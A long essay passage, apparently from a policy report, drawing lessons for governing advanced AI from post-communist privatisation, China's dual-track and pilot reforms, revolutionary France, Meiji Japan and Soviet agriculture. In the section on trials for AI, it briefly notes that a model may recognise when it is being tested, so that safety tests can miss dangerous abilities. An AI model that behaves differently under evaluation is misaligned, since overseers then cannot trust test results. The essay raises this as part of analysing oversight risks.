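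This is the strongest evidence on the question, but it is not fully independent, since Stuckler, King and McKee were among the researchers. Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017), in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, raise further doubts. Healthy young families may have left the fast-privatised towns, which would make those who stayed look sicker. Some firms privatised late because the government had at first forbidden their sale, and their towns may have kept special supplies and other privileges for longer. Vlassov and Vishnevsky also mention demographers who think many deaths in the early 1990s had been delayed from the late 1980s. That could explain a large part of the national rise, but not why the fast towns did worse than the slow ones, unless more deaths had been delayed in the fast towns.

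Even if the 13 per cent estimate is right, it explains only part of the crisis. If fast privatisation had raised every Russian man's risk of death by that much, the death rate in 1994 would have been about 1,660 without it, instead of 1,875, and more than two thirds of the rise since 1990 would remain.

Poland freed its prices quickly but sold its large firms slowly. It had no such rise in deaths, as the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* reports. Defenders of shock therapy often cite Poland for this reason, but its experience is also compatible with the view that only the rapid privatisation was dangerous. A government might sensibly carry out some parts of a reform faster than others, going slowly where a mistake would take away people's jobs and health care at the same time. Russia's big employers had often provided clinics, housing and childcare, and the town councils that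 took over these services had too little money to run them properly.

### The winners who stopped reform halfway

Before these results, most political scientists expected voters to end radical reform. They reasoned that reforms would hurt before they helped, so the losers would vote out the reformers and the next government would undo the changes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski compared reform to crossing a valley to reach a higher hill. Many advisers concluded that reformers should be protected from voters until the benefits arrived.

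Hellman found that voters behaved partly as the theory predicted. They voted out reforming governments in Poland, Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania, but the new governments kept the reforms. The World Bank scored each post-communist country every year on how far it had freed prices, trade and business. Hellman found only two declines in these scores between 1989 and 1994, both small.

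The resistance came from people who had already gained from reform. Suppose a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil low. A manager can buy oil for $2 a barrel at home and sell it abroad for $20. He wants reform to stop there, because freeing the domestic price would end this business and a return to communism would take away his right to export. Bankers who profited from inflation opposed steps to end it, and local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect monopolies in which they had a share.

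Such winners are powerful because they are few. If 1,000 exporters each gain $1 million a year and 10 million people each lose $100, the total gains and losses are equal, but each exporter has a strong incentive to hire a lobbyist and each citizen has hardly any reason to notice. In this partial-reform trap, which Hellman called a partial reform equilibrium, the early winners from a half-finished reform block the rest of it.

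His figures fit the idea. He divided the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had liberalised. The inequality figures are changes in the Gini coefficient, which rises as incomes become more unequal.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in inequality, late 1980s to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
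| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The countries that had partly reformed did worst on both measures, worse than those that had hardly begun. In Russia the richest fifth of the population increased its share of national income by 20 percentage points.

Hellman says that these figures cannot prove a cause. His second group also includes Estonia and Lithuania, which Havrylyshyn and colleagues count among the rapid reformers. Their output fell partly because Soviet trade collapsed, so half-finished reform does not explain all of that loss. The evidence on inequality is more convincing because it matches the mechanism more closely. Havrylyshyn and colleagues also find more billionaires in the gradually reforming former Soviet states, about 0.49 per million people, compared with 0.26 in Central Europe and 0.11 in the Baltic states, though Russia's oil and metals would probably have made some people very rich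 under any strategy.

The economics of trials leaves out this trap. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, a government learns from the first reform and is then free to complete the package or abandon it. In Hellman's account, the winners from the first reform oppose both, and by the time the government knows what to do, they may be rich enough to stop it. A government that gave a few AI companies exclusive licences now and promised competition and higher taxes later would run the same risk, even if the promise were sincere.

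Comprehensive reform does not remove the danger, because some parts always take longer than others. A government can free prices in a day but needs years to break up monopolies or train bank staff. Still, reforming many areas at once shortens the period in which people can profit from the gaps, so they have less wealth to defend.

Hellman's other remedy is for governments to face frequent elections and share power, as the governments that had gone furthest with reform by the mid-1990s did. Poland had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997 and was still one of the leading reformers. Countries with greater political rights had made more reforms (a correlation of 0.78), and so had countries with broader coalition governments (0.72). Hellman argues that elections and coalitions gave a voice to the losers, who had strong reason to want the remaining reforms finished.

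Hellman measured how far governments had reformed, while Popov measured output, so Hellman's result need not contradict Popov's finding that early democracy hurt output. Central Europe had both elections and fairly reliable courts, and it is impossible to tell from either study how much each contributed to the region's success. Both results count against the standard advice of the time, which was to protect reformers from complaints. Popov's result also implies that voters can correct little if the state cannot carry out what they vote for.

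### A destination that already existed

In all these disputes, the reformers knew roughly what kind of economy they were trying to build. The EBRD could score a country between 1 and 4.3 because it knew what a working market economy looked like. Officials could read other countries' company laws, and EU candidates had a list of required changes and an outside body that told them when they had fallen behind.

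Copying was still difficult, because written rules were easier to adopt than the habits and expertise needed to apply them. By 2010 the Baltic states had the top score of 4.3 for free prices, trade and small business, but only 3.54 for harder reforms, such as those to banking and competition policy.

No society with advanced AI exists to copy. Reformers can borrow existing practices, such as aircraft testing or bank inspection, but nobody has seen how these would work together once machines did most of the work. An equivalent of the EBRD could not score a country's progress, because nobody could say what the top of the scale should be. A government that introduced a public income and a tax on AI profits would not know whether it had finished the reform or stopped at a dangerous halfway point.

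After 1989, moving quickly through the dangerous middle stage of reform was attractive partly because people knew that a better system existed. No such model is known for AI, so a government that rushed might end up with an arrangement worse than the one it had left, defended by the people who gained from it. Hellman's second remedy is easier to apply to AI, because people who lose from a half-finished reform can say so, and vote accordingly, without knowing what the finished reform should look like.

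## China's reform by local experiment

China's leaders also began without a finished model to copy. When they started to loosen central planning in 1978, they agreed that the old system was failing but not on what should replace it, and the Communist Party made a market economy its official goal only in 1992. In the meantime, they let markets grow alongside the plan and tried most large reforms in a few places first. The economy grew for decades without a slump like Eastern Europe's, so supporters of piecemeal reform often cite China as their best case.

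### Two prices for the same coal

Under central planning, Chinese planners told a coal mine how much coal to deliver, to whom and at what price. In the 1980s the government kept these quotas and their prices but let producers sell anything above quota at market prices. In "Reform without Losers" (2000), the economists Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland argued that this dual-track system could bring the benefits of a market without making anyone worse off.

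Suppose the plan requires a mine to deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a power station at 50 yuan a tonne. Each tonne costs 40 to dig and is worth 120 to the station. The mine could dig another 40 tonnes at a cost of 70 each, and a brick kiln would pay up to 110 a tonne for them. The mine doesn't dig this extra coal, because it would lose 20 on every tonne at the official price. Suppose that once a market opens, the price there settles at 90.

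| | Mine's gain | Power station's gain | Kiln's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 1,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| All prices freed | 5,800 | 3,000 | 800 | 9,600 |
| Dual track | 1,800 | 7,000 | 800 | 9,600 |

Both reforms add 1,600, because both get the extra coal to the kiln. But freeing all prices also moves 4,000 from the station to the mine, so the station has good reason to oppose it. With two tracks, the station keeps its cheap coal under its quota, so the government doesn't have to work out who would lose or raise taxes to compensate them.

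The quota also matters less as the economy grows. If it stays at 100 tonnes while total output rises by 10 per cent a year from 140 tonnes, its share of output falls from 71 to 28 per cent in ten years. By the 1990s China could abolish most of its planned prices with far less disruption than abolishing them at the start would have caused.

The system works only if the state can enforce the old plan. Lau, Qian and Roland's *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* makes this an explicit condition, along with a plan that producers can meet. In the example, the mine could earn 40 yuan more per tonne by selling the station's coal to another buyer. If nobody stops it, the station loses its supply, as the state factory lost its timber in Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's account of partial reform. By 1991 the Soviet government could no longer enforce many deliveries, so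 Russia probably could not have copied China.

Che and Facchini, in *Dual Track Reforms*, add that the dual-track approach keeps its appeal only if the government controlled both prices and quantities beforehand. If control was incomplete, people can profit by shifting their trades over time, for example by holding back goods until they can sell them on the market, and the reform may leave some people worse off.

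### What the two prices cost

Even in China, anyone with the right connections could buy coal at 50 and sell it at 90. Bramall argues in *Chinese Transition Paths* that such trading created a class of people who grew rich without producing anything, and that much of China's wealth inequality today began with it. According to CUHK Business School's *Chinese Economic Reform*, Lau has nevertheless continued to describe the reforms as having no losers.

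The two claims are partly compatible, because Lau compares people with their own position before the reform, while Bramall compares them with each other. A factory worker could be better off than in 1978 and still resent an official's son who had made a fortune reselling steel. But if the steel was taken from another buyer's quota, that buyer was worse off even by Lau's measure.

In the summer of 1988 the leadership tried to end the system of double prices by freeing most of the prices it still controlled. News of the plan set off panic buying and runs on banks, and the government shelved it within weeks. Prices rose by nearly 19 per cent that year, and anger about inflation and official profiteering fed the protests of 1989. The government could retreat quickly because the planned track was still operating. But the retreat also preserved the gap between the two prices, so people could keep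 profiting from it.

These people resemble the early winners who blocked further reform in the post-communist countries Hellman studied. They did not stop China's reform, perhaps because the planned share of the economy kept shrinking and their opportunities shrank with it.

### From point to surface

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008) called China's way of trying out policies "experimentation under hierarchy". Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann’s “Experimentation Under Hierarchy”*, name its two main elements as pilot projects and "proceeding from point to surface", which means spreading a successful pilot to the rest of the country. Local officials have room to improvise, but the central government decides which trials continue and which lessons to adopt.

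*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) is the fullest study of the system. Wang and Yang conclude that ministries mostly ran trials in unrepresentative places, that local officials put effort into the trials that was not repeated nationally, and that the central government did not fully account for either when it interpreted the results. The detailed numbers come from their 2021 working paper, which used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020.

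Typically, a ministry publishes guidelines and picks several provinces, which choose cities or counties to take part. Each city or county writes its own plan for carrying out the policy. After one or more rounds, the ministry either presents the best sites as models and adopts the policy nationally, or quietly stops expanding the trial. Carbon trading, for example, began with five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national in 2021.

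About 54 per cent of the experiments led to national policies. The rest did not, which suggests that the trials were more than a formality for decisions already made. Popper would have approved of trying a policy under ordinary conditions and keeping the option to stop it. He also wanted people to be free to complain about the results, but the officials who reported on a trial often had a career interest in its success.

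### Why the trials looked better than the policies

The government's planning commission says that test sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang checked this by comparing income per person in the test sites with income in similar places that did not take part, in the year before each experiment. The test sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments. A statistical test rejected representative selection in about half of the experiments. If ministries had chosen sites by lottery, it would have done so in only about one in ten.

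Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage. Leaders with good prospects of promotion therefore joined more trials. Ministers also favoured provinces they knew, and a ministry's experiments in a province rose by 28.8 per cent when its new minister had previously worked there.

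Once a trial began, local governments spent about 5 per cent more on the policy area it covered. Wang and Yang separated this from general growth in spending by comparing it with the same county's spending in other areas and with other counties' spending in the same area. Leaders with stronger career incentives increased spending the most. When a policy went national, the places that adopted it did not spend more.

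Officials in Beijing could have allowed for all this, but they seem to have done so only partly. Some counties earned extra money from land sales during a trial because of their terrain and changes in interest rates, both unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

After national rollout, a policy's effect on local economic growth was on average 74 per cent smaller than in the trial. Some shrinkage is normal, and Wang and Yang cite American energy-saving programmes whose first trials also overstated their benefits. But a ministry that took the Chinese trial results at face value would have expected almost four times the benefit it got.

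A reform of county finances shows how a longer trial can correct for a biased initial sample. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through the cities between them. The first counties to take part were mostly rich, and their economies benefited. Later rounds added poorer counties, which did worse under the reform. Wang and Yang estimate that nationwide the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. A decision after the first rounds would have relied almost entirely on evidence from counties that gained. The government ended the trial in 2015 without adopting the reform nationally.

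### Trials meant to persuade

There may be good reasons to choose unusual sites. Huang (2026), in *Fixed effects as generated regressors*, found that counties specialising in grain were more likely to take part in the trials of farming disaster insurance that began in 2017. Huang suggests that Beijing may have wanted skilled counties that could work out good practices for others to copy. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how to run a policy, but it doesn't show how the policy will work in an average county. Wang and Yang also found that site selection was more biased when the government had not committed to a national timetable, which is when an unbiased test would have been most useful.

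Chen, Luo and Xi (2024), in *Political Stake and Policy Experimentation*, offer a more political explanation. In their model, a reformer needs the consent of a rival faction and designs a trial partly to win it over. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose both factions think a reform has a 40 per cent chance of being good, and the rivals will agree only if they come to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. A perfectly accurate trial would lead to reform 40 per cent of the time. The reformer could instead design an easier trial, which every good reform passes and two thirds of bad ones pass too. The chance that a reform is good, given that it passed, is then

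0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5.

The rivals agree whenever the reform passes its trial, which now happens 80 per cent of the time, and half of the adopted reforms are bad. Nobody has lied to the rivals, who know how easy the trial was.

Chen and colleagues do not think slanted trials are always harmful. Rivals who would lose power through a reform may block it even after an accurate trial shows that it would help the economy, and a slanted trial can overcome their opposition. Chen and colleagues apply the model to the return of family farming in the 1980s, which divided the party because it seemed to threaten collective ownership of land. Counties with moderate political stakes were the most likely to try family farming early.

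A government learns much less from a trial that is this easy to pass. The regional trial of a tax on AI companies, for example, would then be worth less than 1 instead of 37.5.

### Did gradual reform cause the growth?

The economists Jeffrey Sachs, who had advised Poland, and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China owed its success to its starting conditions. In 1978 about 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming, compared with about one in seven in Russia in the 1980s. Chinese farmers could move into new workshops and factories without old ones having to close, while Russia had to shrink much of its industry first. On this view, China would have grown quickly under almost any sensible reform. Vietnam's experience supports the argument, since it was also largely rural and its rapid reform succeeded.

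Comparisons between Chinese counties suggest that local reform still mattered. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* finds that reforms begun by local governments increased growth, mainly by raising productivity. China's general starting conditions cannot explain the differences between counties, because the counties shared them. The early reformers were mostly counties far from the centre of political power, where officials could take risks with less supervision. These counties may have differed in other ways too, and the comparison does not show that rapid reform would have failed. Wang and Yang likewise do not compare trials with adopting policies nationally from the start.

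China's starting conditions also helped make gradual reform possible. Its economy was mostly rural, which let the market track grow quickly, and the state still controlled its officials, so it could enforce the planned track. A government with neither advantage would have had trouble using China's method.

Local experiment also depends on the central government continuing to reward it. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies and found that 82 per cent of those in use by local governments between 2004 and 2020 had begun locally. Since 2013 Beijing has promoted officials for carrying out central policies instead of inventing new ones, and the share of policies that come from the top has risen by 40 per cent. In a later summary, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) put the rise at about 30 per cent and estimate that the economic costs of centralisation have been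 more than four times the benefits. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms on Beijing's instructions.

### Which trials would work for AI

Local trials suit many uses of AI in public services. If one district tries an AI tutor for a year and its pupils learn less, the district can go back to ordinary lessons, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake. A government could avoid much of the bias in China's trials by drawing the sites by lottery, including poor districts from the start, and spending no more per pupil than it could afford nationally. It would also have to publish the failures and stop rewarding officials only for trials that succeed.

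Dual-track reform might help with incomes. A government could keep paying existing pensions on their old terms and fund new benefits from taxes on AI profits, which would give retired people less reason to resist the change. As in China, this would work only if the state could still keep its old promises, which would be hard if tax revenue from wages collapsed.

A state cannot safely use a local trial to find out whether its rules on releasing frontier models are too weak, because a local trial only works if its effects stay local. If one province allowed a company to release an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon, people everywhere could download it, and an epidemic would not stop at the provincial border. There would be no unaffected provinces to compare with and no way to end the trial. Local trials can still test other rules, such as whether companies file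 their incident reports on time.

Developers can test a model in a closed laboratory before release, but these tests can go wrong in much the same ways as China's trials. The developer often chooses the tests and profits if the model passes, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Chinese ministries could discover in a second round of trials that a policy did not suit poorer counties, but if a laboratory test misses a dangerous ability, people may find out only after the model is in use around the world.

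## Radical reform after revolutions

China's leaders kept control of their officials while they experimented, whereas revolutionaries often begin by dismantling the authority they would need to carry out a reform or reverse it.

### Burke's prediction

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, published in November 1790, Edmund Burke predicted that the revolution would end in military rule. Burke, a member of the British parliament, had sympathised with the American colonists, but he objected to how much the French were changing at once. In little more than a year, the National Assembly had abolished feudal privileges, taken over the Church's land, replaced the old provinces and ended noble titles. Burke thought that inherited institutions contained more experience than one generation could work out for itself. He accepted change, but he wanted reformers to alter the faulty part and keep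 the rest, as he thought England had done when it replaced its king in 1688.

Burke's prediction about the French Revolution mainly concerned obedience. The French had obeyed their government out of habit and out of loyalty to the king, the nobility, the Church and the courts. Once the National Assembly had weakened all of these at the same time, it had little to rely on except the army. But it had also told soldiers that they were citizens, and that citizens should obey only rulers they had chosen. Burke expected soldiers to apply this to their officers and remain mutinous until a popular general won their personal loyalty. At that point, he warned, "the person who really commands the army is your master".

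Napoleon Bonaparte seized power nine years after Burke's forecast, and his soldiers drove elected deputies out of their chamber. The forecast was impressive, but it is only one case. France had been at war since 1792, and the war gave its generals fame and large armies. Burke's argument does not depend on a war, so it is hard to know whether he was right for the reason he gave.

Popper feared that reformers would become dictators in order to finish their plan, while Burke feared that they would lose power to someone else because they had destroyed people's reasons for obeying them. Elections protect against the first danger, but they protect against the second only if the army respects the results. Advanced AI could make the second danger worse, because the general Burke imagined had to win over his soldiers, and someone who controlled an army of machines would not need to.

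Napoleon also undid some of the revolution's least popular measures, though like any dictator, he chose which mistakes to correct. He made peace with the Catholic Church in 1801 and later restored the seven-day week, which the revolutionaries had replaced with a ten-day one.

### What French armies left behind in Germany

The economist Friedrich Hayek later made a similar argument about prosperity: good institutions have to evolve because nobody can design them. If he was right, places where an invading army imposed a new legal system should have suffered economically. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues tested this in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011) by studying Germany, parts of which the French ruled between 1792 and 1815. The French introduced equality before the law, ended feudal dues and abolished the guilds, which had controlled who could practise a trade. The occupation was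 somewhat like an experiment because the French chose territories for military and ideological reasons rather than for their economic prospects.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 19 territories, eight of which the French had ruled for between three and 19 years. They measured prosperity by the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The table leaves out the territories east of the Elbe, where feudalism had been stronger.

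| Year | French-ruled territories | Other western territories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

The gap had already grown between 1750 and 1800, mostly before French rule began. After the reforms it did not widen again until the second half of the nineteenth century, when modern industry was spreading through Germany. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this delay occurred because the reforms had made it easier to start new businesses, which mattered most once there were new industries to enter. In their main estimate, each year of French rule added 0.63 percentage points to the urban share in 1900, or 12 points after 19 years of French rule. The margin of error is wide enough that this result could be due to chance. Taken together, the estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 pass or narrowly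 miss the usual test of statistical significance when larger territories are given more weight, but clearly fail it when all territories are weighted equally.

They also built an index of the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. Each extra year was associated with an urbanisation rate about 0.29 percentage points higher. By 1900 the index was 18 years higher in the French-ruled territories than in the other western ones, which would account for about five percentage points of the gap in urbanisation.

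Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject nearly all of this. They drop the abolition of serfdom from the index, because serfdom had practically disappeared in much of western Germany before the French came, and they change 31 of the 57 remaining dates. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues date the civil code in most unoccupied states to 1900, when a national code took effect. Kopsidis and Bromley reply that these states had established equality before the law decades earlier by other means, such as new constitutions. By their dates, the French-ruled territories were only about four years ahead in 1900. At 0.29 points a year, that lead would explain little more than one point of the gap, though the 0.29 would change with the new dates.

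Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that the length of French rule is a good guide to how early a territory reformed. Even on the original reform dates, the unoccupied territories built up years of reform faster than those the French had ruled for three or six years. They attribute the growth of towns to coal. Three territories had become major coal producers by 1900, and the French had ruled two of them, the Rhineland and the Ruhr. Acemoglu and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without the Ruhr and found a similar effect. But the Rhineland also had coal, and it was by far the larger of the two territories that the French ruled for 19 years.

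The criticism has weak points as well. Kopsidis and Bromley explain the growth of towns partly by the falling share of workers in farming, which is almost another way of describing the same change. They also say only 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, but the share calculated from the populations in their table is 14 per cent.

The German evidence therefore does not show that sweeping reform made people richer. But it counts against the idea that designed institutions must fail, since neither side of the debate found lasting economic damage from the French reforms. Still, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the occupation brought plunder and suffering, so faster growth later would not show that the occupation was good for the people who lived through it.

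The two sides agree more about which reforms lasted. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, which the French had ruled for six years or less, the old dynasties returned and tried to reverse the changes. In the Rhineland, which the French had ruled for 19 years, a new elite that had gained from the reforms persuaded its Prussian rulers to keep the French legal codes. This elite resembles Hellman's winners, except that it defended an existing reform instead of blocking further ones. It would probably have defended a bad reform just as hard if it had profited from it for as long.

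### Japan after 1868

Foreign armies threatened Japan but did not occupy it, and its own leaders carried out the reforms. In 1868 members of the hereditary warrior class, the samurai, overthrew the shogun, a military ruler whose family had governed for more than 250 years. In August 1871 the new government abolished the roughly 300 domains through which local lords had collected taxes and kept armies. It founded an education ministry four days later, according to *The Establishment of the Department of Education*, part of the official history published by the present ministry, MEXT.

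The ministry's school plan of 1872 was as ambitious as anything in revolutionary France. Western governments had taken over schooling in stages, but Center for History and New Media's *Educational Reform in Japan (19th c.)* describes the Japanese plan as one "sudden, systematic, sweeping intervention". It divided the country into eight university districts, each with 32 middle-school districts, each with 210 primary schools. That made

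8 × 32 × 210 = 53,760

primary schools. By the middle of the decade Japan had fewer than half that number. Parents had to pay fees and do without their children's work, and in some places rioters destroyed the new schools.

In 1877 Tanaka Fujimaro, the deputy education minister, set up a committee to draft a new school system. He had visited the United States twice and now thought local control would help schools suit local conditions, according to MEXT's *The Drafting and Proclamation of the 1879 Education Order*. The new law of September 1879 abolished the school districts and left most decisions to elected local committees. This overcorrected the 1872 plan. MEXT's *Elementary School System* reports that many committees used their freedom to undo what that plan had achieved. After widespread criticism, the government restored national control in December 1880, and in 1885 it reduced the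 cost to local communities.

The government took seven years to replace the first plan but only 15 months to replace the second. The second correction was probably easier because officials were returning to central control, which they had tried before. Both corrections kept the goal of universal schooling, so the government was revising a comprehensive design piece by piece. The process was still slow. The University of Manchester's *Education in Japan, 1900-1945* dates the lasting form of the school system to around 1900.

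Banno and Ohno (2010), in *The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan*, explain why the government could change course during the Meiji emperor's reign. Its leaders fell into four groups, each with a different main goal: industry, foreign conquest, a parliament or a constitution. No group could govern alone, so each needed allies who disagreed with it about something. In 1873 ministers returning from a long study tour of the West overruled a plan to send an envoy to Korea, which might have led to war. Five councillors resigned, and three months later four of them publicly petitioned for an elected parliament. One of them, Itagaki Taisuke, was back in government the year after the petition. The government also gave up running factories and announced in 1881 that it would sell them.

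Banno and Ohno are too generous in saying that these struggles hardly ever caused lasting grudges. Politicians could survive losing an argument if they kept to politics, but two of the five councillors who resigned in 1873 did not. Eto Shimpei led a revolt and was executed within months, and Saigo Takamori died leading a much larger one in 1877. Discontented samurai assassinated the leading industrialiser, Okubo Toshimichi, the next year.

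Very few people in Japan could take part in the argument over reform. Samurai were about 1.3 per cent of the population, but 52 of the 55 prominent leaders whom Banno and Ohno list came from their class. The rest of the population could object mainly by rioting or by keeping their children home from school. From 1875 the government also imprisoned newspaper editors who attacked it. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, notes that Japan's institutions developed without political participation.

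The order of the reforms probably helped too. The government first took control of taxes and the army, and only then tried to run schools everywhere. It promised a constitution in 1881 and issued one in 1889, after more than a decade of debate and study of foreign examples. If it had tried to enforce the school plan while 300 lords still had their own armies, it would have struggled to carry out or correct the plan.

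### Two Soviet policies, four decisions

The Soviet Union is a harder test because its rulers had no public critic like Itagaki to argue with. During the civil war that followed the revolution of 1917, the Bolshevik government nationalised industry, banned most private trade and sent armed squads to take grain from peasants, policies that became known as War Communism. Peasants sowed less because the state would take whatever they did not need, and by 1920 the output of large factories had fallen to less than a fifth of its level before the First World War.

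Popper argued that rulers who plan a whole society cannot learn from their mistakes, because frightened people do not report them. But some Soviet leaders knew early on that the policy was failing. In February 1920 Leon Trotsky, who commanded the Red Army, proposed replacing the seizures with a tax, and the party's Central Committee voted him down.

A year later, tens of thousands of peasants were fighting the government in Tambov province, and workers were on strike in Petrograd. In March 1921 the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the revolution's keenest supporters, also rebelled. In February Lenin had drafted a tax like Trotsky's, and a party congress adopted it during the Kronstadt revolt. The tax was set at about 3.9 million tonnes of grain, down from a target of 6.9 million for the seizures, and peasants could sell what they had left. This was the start of the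 New Economic Policy, which came too late to prevent a famine that killed about five million people. But the government admitted the famine and let American relief workers feed about ten million people a day.

The same congress banned organised factions within the party. This made it harder for anyone to oppose the next mistake.

From late 1929, Joseph Stalin forced peasants to give up their farms and join collective ones. By March 1930 more than half of peasant households had joined, at least on paper. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the police recorded more than 13,000 disturbances that year. Stalin then published an article blaming local officials for being "dizzy with success" and allowed peasants to leave. Within months the share of households in collective farms fell to less than a quarter. But the police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and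 1931, including many who might have led further resistance, and by mid-1932 about 60 per cent of households were in collective farms.

The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed roughly six to eight million people, many of them in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Stalin knew about it, because Ukrainian officials asked him for relief and the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about officials torturing peasants to find hidden grain. The government lowered some quotas and lent some grain, but it kept the collective farms, denied the famine and stopped starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. In 1932 it also exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 8.5 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

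| Decision | Did the rulers know the policy was failing? | Could the people it harmed threaten them? | What the rulers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain seizures, 1920 | Yes, at least in part | Not yet seriously | Kept the policy |
| Grain seizures, 1921 | Yes | Yes, through revolts and strikes | Replaced it |
| Collective farms, 1930 | Yes | Yes, through riots in much of the countryside | Retreated for some months |
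| Collective farms, 1932–33 | Yes | Hardly | Kept the policy |

Popper's claim is too strong, since Soviet planners reversed course twice. He was right that they would learn late and only after terrible suffering. But ignorance was not always the main obstacle. Bad news had much more effect on policy when it came with a danger to the rulers. This was not simply a difference between Lenin and Stalin, because Stalin also retreated in 1930.

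By 1932, the threat had changed. Russia had also lost about half its horses, and many of the most experienced farmers were in exile or dead, so going back to family farms would have been much harder than in 1930. The policy became harder to reverse each month that Stalin continued it.

Soviet peasants had some power because the government needed their grain and needed their sons as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could free governments from such needs. If it did, a government might know exactly how much harm its policy was doing and have no pressing reason to stop.

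### How much a few cases can show

Reformers seem to have corrected their mistakes more easily when they knew of another arrangement that worked. Japan's leaders could study several foreign school systems. The Bolsheviks had no socialist economy to copy, but in 1921 peasants and traders still remembered how markets worked. No society has yet adapted to advanced AI, so reformers have no such example to study, and keeping old arrangements in working order may be the best available substitute.

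Criticism also mattered, even when only a small elite was free to offer it. Trotsky lost the vote in 1920, but his proposal was already familiar when the party needed it a year later. By 1932 open criticism of Stalin's policy could end a critic's career or life. There is weaker evidence that making reforms in a sensible order helps. The idea fits Japan, but the Bolsheviks abandoned grain seizures without having followed any such order.

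All of this comes from a handful of famous cases, and historians remember them because they turned out unusually well or badly. Suppose someone compares four cases and looks for a feature that was present in every success and absent from every failure. A feature with no effect at all, present in each case with a chance of one half, would fit perfectly one time in 16. If the researcher considers ten such features, the chance that at least one fits is

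1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

Historians can suggest far more than ten differences between Meiji Japan and Soviet Russia, including their size, their neighbours and whether they had just fought a civil war. Comparing Soviet decisions with each other is a little better, because the same party stayed in power and two of the decisions concerned the same policy under the same ruler, but other things changed besides the threat to the government.

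How successful a reform looks can also depend on when it is judged. In 1889, Japan looks like a model of self-correction. But its new constitution put the armed forces under the emperor instead of the cabinet, and by the 1930s officers were starting wars that ministers could not stop. Burke would have recognised this problem, though he might have expected it to appear 40 years sooner.

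## Writing constitutions at once, in stages or by amendment

Under Japan's constitution of 1889, only the emperor could propose an amendment. No emperor did so until 1946, after Japan had lost the Second World War. People who write a constitution must therefore choose the basic rules of government and decide how later generations may change them. They can settle both at once, work in stages, or amend the constitution they already have.

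### A short opening

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that basic political change needs unusual public engagement. His *We the People*, whose first volume appeared in 1991, contrasts ordinary politics with constitutional politics. Most of the time, according to The New Republic's *New Deals*, people have other things to do and leave decisions to elected politicians. Occasionally a question of principle engages so many citizens for so long that their answer deserves more authority than an ordinary law. Ackerman calls such a period a constitutional moment and at first identified three in American history: the founding, the years after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s.

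The New Deal is controversial because nobody changed the constitution's text. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* summarises a process in which a party proposes laws that the constitution, as judges then read it, does not allow. Voters elect the party, it enacts the laws, and its opponents accept them when they return to power. The Republicans regained the presidency in 1953, 17 years after Franklin Roosevelt's landslide of 1936, and kept most of his programme. The last step can therefore take a generation, so a government could not use this test during an AI crisis to find out whether it had the public's lasting consent.

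Ackerman's *The Future of Liberal Revolution* (1992) applied these ideas to the fall of communism. He advised new governments to write a constitution quickly, before the revolutionary movement split into parties that each wanted rules to suit themselves. People who have just overthrown a regime have great moral authority but few reliable officials. Ackerman thought they should use that authority to write a constitution, which takes broad agreement but little administration, rather than to conduct purges and trials, which take a lot of administration.

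Balcerowicz gave much the same reason for rapid economic reform. But Poland did not follow Ackerman's advice. It made partial changes to its old constitution for years and finished a new one only in 1997. That constitution is still in force, so a country that misses the early opportunity can still produce a lasting constitution.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist who studied the same countries, pointed out that people should write a constitution calmly, because it should last indefinitely. But they nearly always write one during or just after a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the birth of a new state. Many of them are then angry or afraid, and the politicians among them are wondering which rules would help them win the next election. Sweden, one of the few exceptions, replaced its main constitutional law in 1974 after about 20 years of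 official inquiries and debate.

Elster compared the drafters in Eastern Europe to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Parliaments wrote the new rules while governing under the old ones, and had to rely on some of these while they replaced others.

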